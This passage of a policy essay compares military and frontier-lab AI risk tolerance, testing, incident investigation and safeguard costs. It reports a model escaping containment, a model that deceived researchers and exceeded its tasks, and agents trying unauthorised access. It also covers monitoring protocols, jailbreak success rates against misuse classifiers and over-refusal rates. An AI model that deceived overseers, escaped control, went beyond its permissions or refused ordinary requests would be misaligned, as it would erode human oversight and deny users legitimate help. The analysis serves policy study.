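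Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, who didn't know whether Claude played any part, said a human makes the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired general with no stated role in the inquiry, also believes a person made the final decision.

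These statements could all be true. If a database listed the school as a military building, Maven could have retrieved the entry as its specification required, and an officer could have approved the strike without checking a recent image. The software would then pass verification but fail validation, and the military would need better data. Or the images may have been good enough and a model may have misread them, in which case it would need a better model. In either case the military would also need people with enough time to check. Newsweek reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once, so this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, but the Pentagon's records should.

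The two-board system is little help here because it covers accidents, and a missile hitting the building its planners chose doesn't normally count as one. Commanders investigate such strikes themselves, and no law requires a public report like the one that follows an aircraft crash.

### Protected testimony for lab staff

An engineer at a lab who ignored strange network traffic has the same reason to keep quiet as the mechanic. Logs would show the traffic but not why she ignored it. She may have been covering for a colleague, or past alarms may have been false so often that nobody read them. A lab can promise not to punish her for explaining, but only the law can prevent a court from ordering the lab to hand over the interview notes.

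Opponents of such protection fear that it would shelter the company. A lab that had harmed someone could put every damaging fact into a confidential safety interview, then tell victims that the law forbids disclosure. This objection is right if the confidential investigation is the only one. The military system is tolerable because a second board gets all the facts, questions the witnesses again and publishes a report.

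The law could answer the objection by protecting only what witnesses tell the safety investigators. A second investigation would have the power to demand logs, transcripts, emails, configuration files and model weights, which, like cockpit recordings, exist whether or not anyone cooperates. Employees could still give the same facts to a regulator, a court or a journalist, and companies would gain no immunity from lawsuits. The public would probably learn more than it does now, because companies can already keep much of an internal inquiry secret by having lawyers run it.

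Until such a law exists, labs should let outside evaluators interview staff and should promise not to retaliate, without claiming any legal privilege. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but it does not create any investigators.

### A permanent board

Several proposals would create a permanent body to deal with AI failures. In Common Dreams, the advocates Arnold and Llerena call for a federal investigator modeled on the NTSB, with power to compel documents and testimony. A draft bill from Senator Warner's office (2026) would set up an AI Risk Board at NIST, and DiMolfetta (2026) covers a bipartisan bill that would create a cyber and AI review board. A bill announced by Representative Lieu's office would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve evidence, including model weights. That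 requirement is worth passing even without a board, because a lab that retires a model may delete the only copy that could be used to reproduce the failure.

House Democrats plan to investigate AI companies and seek new rules, while Republicans complain that agencies aren't enforcing existing laws (Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). A board could serve both aims because regulators need reliable facts to enforce both existing and new laws.

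A board that investigates AI incidents would itself need protection. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022 to investigate major hacks, could not compel testimony, and in January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were studying Chinese break-ins at US telephone companies. An AI board should have subpoena power, a permanent staff and members with fixed terms. The Air Force assembles a new board for each crash, but its permanent safety center trains investigators and keeps the records. The labs had too many incidents in the summer of 2026 for investigators to start from nothing each time.

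### Faster accounts from the Pentagon

The Pentagon could report failures as quickly as the labs do. OpenAI and Anthropic published usable accounts within weeks. Anthropic's first version was partly wrong, which is a fair reason to separate facts from causes in an early report but a weak reason to wait nine months. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report about 30 days after a serious crash and addresses the cause later.

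Title 10 already has a similar rule for military aircraft accidents. On request, a service must release unclassified facts before its final report if doing so won't harm the investigation or national security. Congress could extend the rule to strikes that kill civilians and set a 30-day deadline. For Minab, the Pentagon could have stated in its first report whose missiles hit the school, how old the images were, whether software recommended the target and whether a person checked it. It could have answered all of these without revealing how a satellite or an informant works.

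## What each side's tolerance for risk costs

People can be harmed while they wait for a system to be tested, as well as after they get it. Defense programs and frontier labs have taken different public positions on which risk worries them more.

### The stated positions

In the Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth told senior leaders that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He ordered them to eliminate "blockers" in testing and in approvals to operate, and he created a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive any requirement that doesn't come from statute. In a speech three days later, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

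The board can't waive DOT&E's approval of a major program's test plan, or the report that must reach Congress before full production, because Title 10 requires both. But the strategy's wording appears to let the board waive Manual 5000.101's independent test set, the accreditation of simulations and the signatures under MIL-STD-882E, because these are department policy. The strategy's unclassified text doesn't require the board to publish its waivers or record the risks it accepts.

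Hegseth also ordered measures of how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but not of how often it fails. A project leader who wants good monthly figures therefore has a reason to shorten testing.

Labs promise to wait when a model isn't safe enough, as OpenAI does for models at the High level. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI also competes hard on speed. It launched three GPT-6 models in September 2026 alone, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

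Neither Hegseth nor OpenAI quantified these positions, so an outsider can't tell how much expected harm either would accept to gain a month.

### When another month of testing is worthwhile

Suppose a system has passed its tests so far but still has a serious defect with probability *p*. Another month of testing would find the defect with probability *d*, and finding it would prevent harm *H*. Waiting a month costs *C*. The extra month is worthwhile if

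*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*

All the numbers in the next two examples are invented.

An army at war wants the drone tool, which would save two soldiers a month by spotting enemy vehicles before they attack. There is a 10 percent chance that the tool mistakes buses for troop carriers at dusk. A month of testing has a 50 percent chance of revealing this. If nobody finds the defect, it will lead to a strike that kills 20 civilians. On average, testing would save

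0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1

life, while waiting would cost two. If every life counts equally, the army should field the tool now. In peacetime, when waiting costs no lives, it should test.

Delaying the tool to look for this defect endangers soldiers, while the defect itself endangers civilians. A commander who considered only his own troops would therefore never order the delay, however many civilians the defect might kill. The army also cannot undo the harm by correcting the software after the first strike.

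The army can avoid much of the dilemma by approving one use at a time. Suppose it first used the tool only to warn its own convoys, and this saved 1.5 of the two soldiers. Waiting another month to use the tool for targeting would then lead to 0.5 deaths on average and prevent one, so the army should finish testing before letting the tool influence strikes.

Now suppose a lab wants to publish a model's weights for anyone to download. A month's delay would cost the lab $50 million in profit and its customers $30 million in lost benefits. There is a 2 percent chance that the model has a flaw that would let criminals use it to disable hospital computers, and testing has a 50 percent chance of finding it. The attacks would do $10 billion in damage. The lab would bear a tenth of that, through lawsuits and lost business. If the lab instead kept the weights on its own servers, it could withdraw the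 model when the attacks began, limiting the damage to $1 billion.

| Whose costs count | How the lab releases the model | Expected harm that testing prevents | Cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | Downloadable weights | $100 million | $80 million | Test |
| Everyone's | Lab's own servers | $10 million | $80 million | Release and monitor |
| The lab's only | Downloadable weights | $10 million | $50 million | Release |
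| The lab's only | Lab's own servers | $1 million | $50 million | Release |

The lab's interest conflicts with everyone else's only for the downloadable model, which the lab can't recall. The lab can withdraw a model it keeps on its own servers, but that won't help if one answer has already taught someone to make a weapon, or if the model has copied its weights elsewhere.

Competition can make even a conscientious lab release too early. Suppose a rival is about to publish a model with the same flaw, and criminals would use that model to do 60 percent of the damage anyway. Waiting would then prevent only $40 million in expected harm and cost $80 million. The rival can reason the same way, so both release. If both waited, neither would lose customers to the other, and the main cost would be $30 million in lost benefits for each lab's customers. Testing would prevent at least $100 million in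 expected harm, provided whichever lab found the flaw told the other.

Hegseth's strategy also describes military AI as a race. An adversary's progress can make it more harmful to delay a system that affects fighting, but it doesn't make defects in American systems less dangerous. An American targeting tool that mistook buses for troop carriers would kill as many people whether or not China had fielded one with the same fault. The strategy applies its rule to projects that range from office software to agents for "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Both *H* and *C* vary greatly across that range.

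### What operational testing costs and saves

Operational testing is cheap compared with the systems it examines. DOT&E has in the past estimated it at around 1 percent of a typical major program's acquisition cost, or about $100 million for a $10 billion program. That estimate doesn't include the cost of waiting for the results.

Hegseth said his cuts to DOT&E, which left fewer people to oversee each program, would save about $300 million a year. The office cost roughly $377 million a year and was evaluating more than 230 systems, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*. That is about $1.6 million per system. The cuts would remove about four-fifths of the office's budget. Much of that budget paid for outside experts at organizations such as the Institute for Defense Analyses, and the department will save less if the military services have to hire similar experts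 themselves.

Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* disagreed about the cuts to the Defense Department's testing office. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, thought scaling the office back "might make some sense" because its scope had grown, and called its work valuable but "burdensome". Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, summed up the appeal of the cuts as "No testers, no failures" and predicted that the office would "unquestionably fail" at its mission.

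The F-35 shows that buying before testing is finished can be expensive. The Pentagon began production years before it completed flight testing. In 2013, GAO reported that modifying aircraft already on order to fix problems found in testing would cost an estimated $1.7 billion. That is more than five years of the promised savings from DOT&E. In 2012, Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting acquisition chief, called the early production decision "acquisition malpractice". A larger DOT&E might not have prevented that decision, because the department knew testing was unfinished when it placed the orders.

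The KC-46 tanker shows that finding a defect isn't enough either. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites the tanker's Remote Viewing System, the cameras crew members use to guide the refueling boom, as the kind of problem DOT&E is supposed to prevent. Testers had already found serious faults in the cameras when the Air Force accepted its first tanker in January 2019, and the system needed a substantial redesign. In the formula, *d* has to include the chance that someone acts on the finding, and the Barrier Removal Board could lower that chance even if testers do their jobs perfectly.

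In December 2025, GAO reported that testing, which program managers often blame for delays, often just reveals that a program's plans were unrealistic from the start. Across 79 major programs, the expected time to deliver a first usable capability averaged about 12 years, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019. Operational testing can't account for most of that time. A 2011 Pentagon review likewise found little evidence that testers typically caused delays or higher costs.

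Testers do cause some delays that bring no benefit. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that testers historically withheld most findings until they had signed the final report, so engineers started repairs late. Sharing findings immediately would save time without adding risk. GAO also recommended involving testers before a program settles its acquisition strategy, and testing in repeated short cycles. The department agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five. In November 2025, Hegseth ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline its requirements. That could remove needless paperwork, but also tests that would find defects like the bad cameras.

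### What waiting costs military users

For software, a delay of a few months can matter more than the cost of the tests. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that bureaucratic delays in approving military software can have a "devastating cost". The harm is hard to measure because nobody records the attacks that a tool would have prevented if it had arrived sooner.

The time office workers lose is easier to estimate. The official who told Vincent that 20 minutes' work at home took four hours on government systems was giving only a personal estimate, and blamed missing tools rather than slow testing. Another official at the same conference wouldn't let staff bring in a document unless they had run it "through AI at least once". When officials are this enthusiastic, delays do more harm, but the effects of any defect in the model also spread more quickly.

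In another example, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that a model could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time, according to Fortune (2026). Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020. If a model saved 195 hours on each, a month's delay in using the model would waste about 23,000 hours, or $2.3 million at an assumed $100 an hour. The true figure is probably lower, because many reports are shorter and someone has to check the drafts.

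That is a real drawback, and mistakes in a draft are easy to reverse. An official can correct the report before sending it, or send a correction afterward. The Pentagon is therefore right to accept imperfect models quickly for office work, as long as they can't reach other systems. The same reasoning doesn't apply to software that recommends targets, because deaths like those of the children in Minab can't be reversed, whatever caused that strike.

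### What caution has cost the labs

OpenAI has paused frontier training twice. The first pause, in the summer of 2026, lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced the pause on August 18, although smaller-scale training continued.

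The second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, after a model escaped containment. It covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the controls that followed. Together the two pauses lasted about 25 days.

OpenAI gave no cost estimate for either pause. The three GPT-6 launches in September suggest that the first pause didn't disrupt its releases much, although those models may have been nearly finished when it began. Anthropic also paused some advanced training, Nolan (2026) reported on September 2 in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

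OpenAI also gave up a product. According to Gangwar, it had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it wouldn't release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited roughly a month longer than planned for an upgrade.

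The improvement that OpenAI held back was closely tied to the fault. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorized behavior. The same persistence could help the report-writing agent finish a difficult report or lead it to try a colleague's password. Anthropic had faced a similar trade-off with Claude Mythos 5 and made the opposite choice, which it later called a mistake.

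OpenAI's new monitoring rules also require its researchers to accept delays when they are uncertain. The system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity in training or testing. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run, according to Fortune (2026). Hegseth, by contrast, instructed officials to proceed when they are unsure. OpenAI's rule still tolerates some risk, because an agent working at the pace of Mythos 5's worst run could take between 55 and 190 actions in that hour.

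### What safeguards cost

OpenAI's monitoring needs extra computing equal to 20 percent of what the monitored model activity uses. If OpenAI monitored half of its models' activity, the extra computing would be about 10 percent of the total. The company has said it won't pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. It will still have less computing for research or for serving users. Stronger physical and network security is a further burden, mostly because it slows researchers down.

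Misuse classifiers can block users' harmless requests and raise the lab's expenses. In early 2025, Anthropic reported results for classifiers designed to block help with chemical and biological weapons, among other dangers. In automated tests, they cut the success rate of attempts to get past the model's safeguards from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also increased computing costs by 23.7 percent and refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. On a million harmless requests a day, that would mean 3,800 more refusals.

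A year later, Anthropic reported that a new design needed only about 1 percent more computing and refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. That improvement is strong evidence that the tradeoff between safety and speed isn't fixed. It also shows why a lab should keep measuring refusals. A hospital's security staff may need help with the same software flaw that criminals want to exploit, and if the model refuses, the lab may never learn that the hospital went unprotected.

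### Commitments under competition

Competition has weakened some of the labs' promises. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to assess new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. Both explanations may be true, but automated tests can't fully make up for a shorter testing period. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months.

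OpenAI loosened its written rules the same month, and Anthropic did so in February 2026, both partly because of what rivals might do. This is the same reasoning that leads the two labs to both release a flawed model. The changes also make the problem worse, since each lab can now expect less restraint from the other.

Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. At the time, OpenAI was so short of computing that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A training pause can free computing for customers, so OpenAI would have given up less than usual by pausing.

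Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that competition "drives progress" and helps prevent a concentration of power, but called for limits on how far AI's abilities exceed people's. Under their proposal, labs would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each agreed threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that they said OpenAI's own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. The proposal doesn't yet specify the first threshold or how a lab would pass the check.

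A government can solve this problem by making every lab wait, but so far the US government has mostly made requests of individual companies. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The administration also wants new models on military networks within 30 days of public release. These two positions are compatible if officials worry mainly about who can use a model, but a defect in the model would affect soldiers as well as the public.

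### Whether a practice brings its risk tolerance with it

Some practices do not depend on a particular tolerance for risk. Secret test data show how well a model performs, and a hash shows whether its weights have changed, but neither determines how good the model has to be. A lab could adopt both from defense without accepting the Pentagon's view of speed.

Other practices include a tolerance for risk. A lab that adopted MIL-STD-882E unchanged would also adopt its rule that a sufficiently senior person may accept a High risk. In the military, that person weighs the risk against a mission that elected leaders have chosen, whereas a lab executive would weigh possible deaths among strangers against revenue. The lab could use the standard's method for finding and ranking hazards but set a limit on risk that no executive may exceed.

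Safety cases have moved to frontier AI without the limits that give them force in Britain. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. That acknowledgment makes it less likely that military buyers will take the term at face value, a danger Khlaaf and Myers West warned of.

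The Pentagon has adopted the software industry's tolerance for risk. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, wants to field commercial technology when it is 80 percent ready, "find out what's broken, fix it, iterate again", as Gianfortune reported for GovCIO Media. This works for a website because the company can restore the previous version, and it can work for a chatbot that drafts memos. If the Pentagon used this approach for targeting, it would be assuming that mistakes there are also reversible, and some of the remaining faults would harm civilians before anyone fixed them.

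The department has been much more careful not to adopt the labs' tolerance for risk. Its strategy requires contracts to allow "any lawful use". In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects this to create tension with commercial safety guardrails and suggests that companies may need separate products for the military. A separate product could suit both sides, but the lab's decision that its public model was safe enough to release wouldn't apply to it, so the Pentagon would have to make its own decision with its own evidence.

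Waivers need the most care when borrowed in either direction. A commander under attack may have good reason to skip a test, and a lab may have good reason to rush out a fix for a dangerous flaw. A rival's launch date or a monthly ranking of deployment speed is a much weaker reason. For each waiver, the Barrier Removal Board could record which harm the requirement was meant to prevent, who would suffer it and whether the department could reverse it. Each waiver should also expire on a set date, after which the program would have to run the skipped test or stop using the system.
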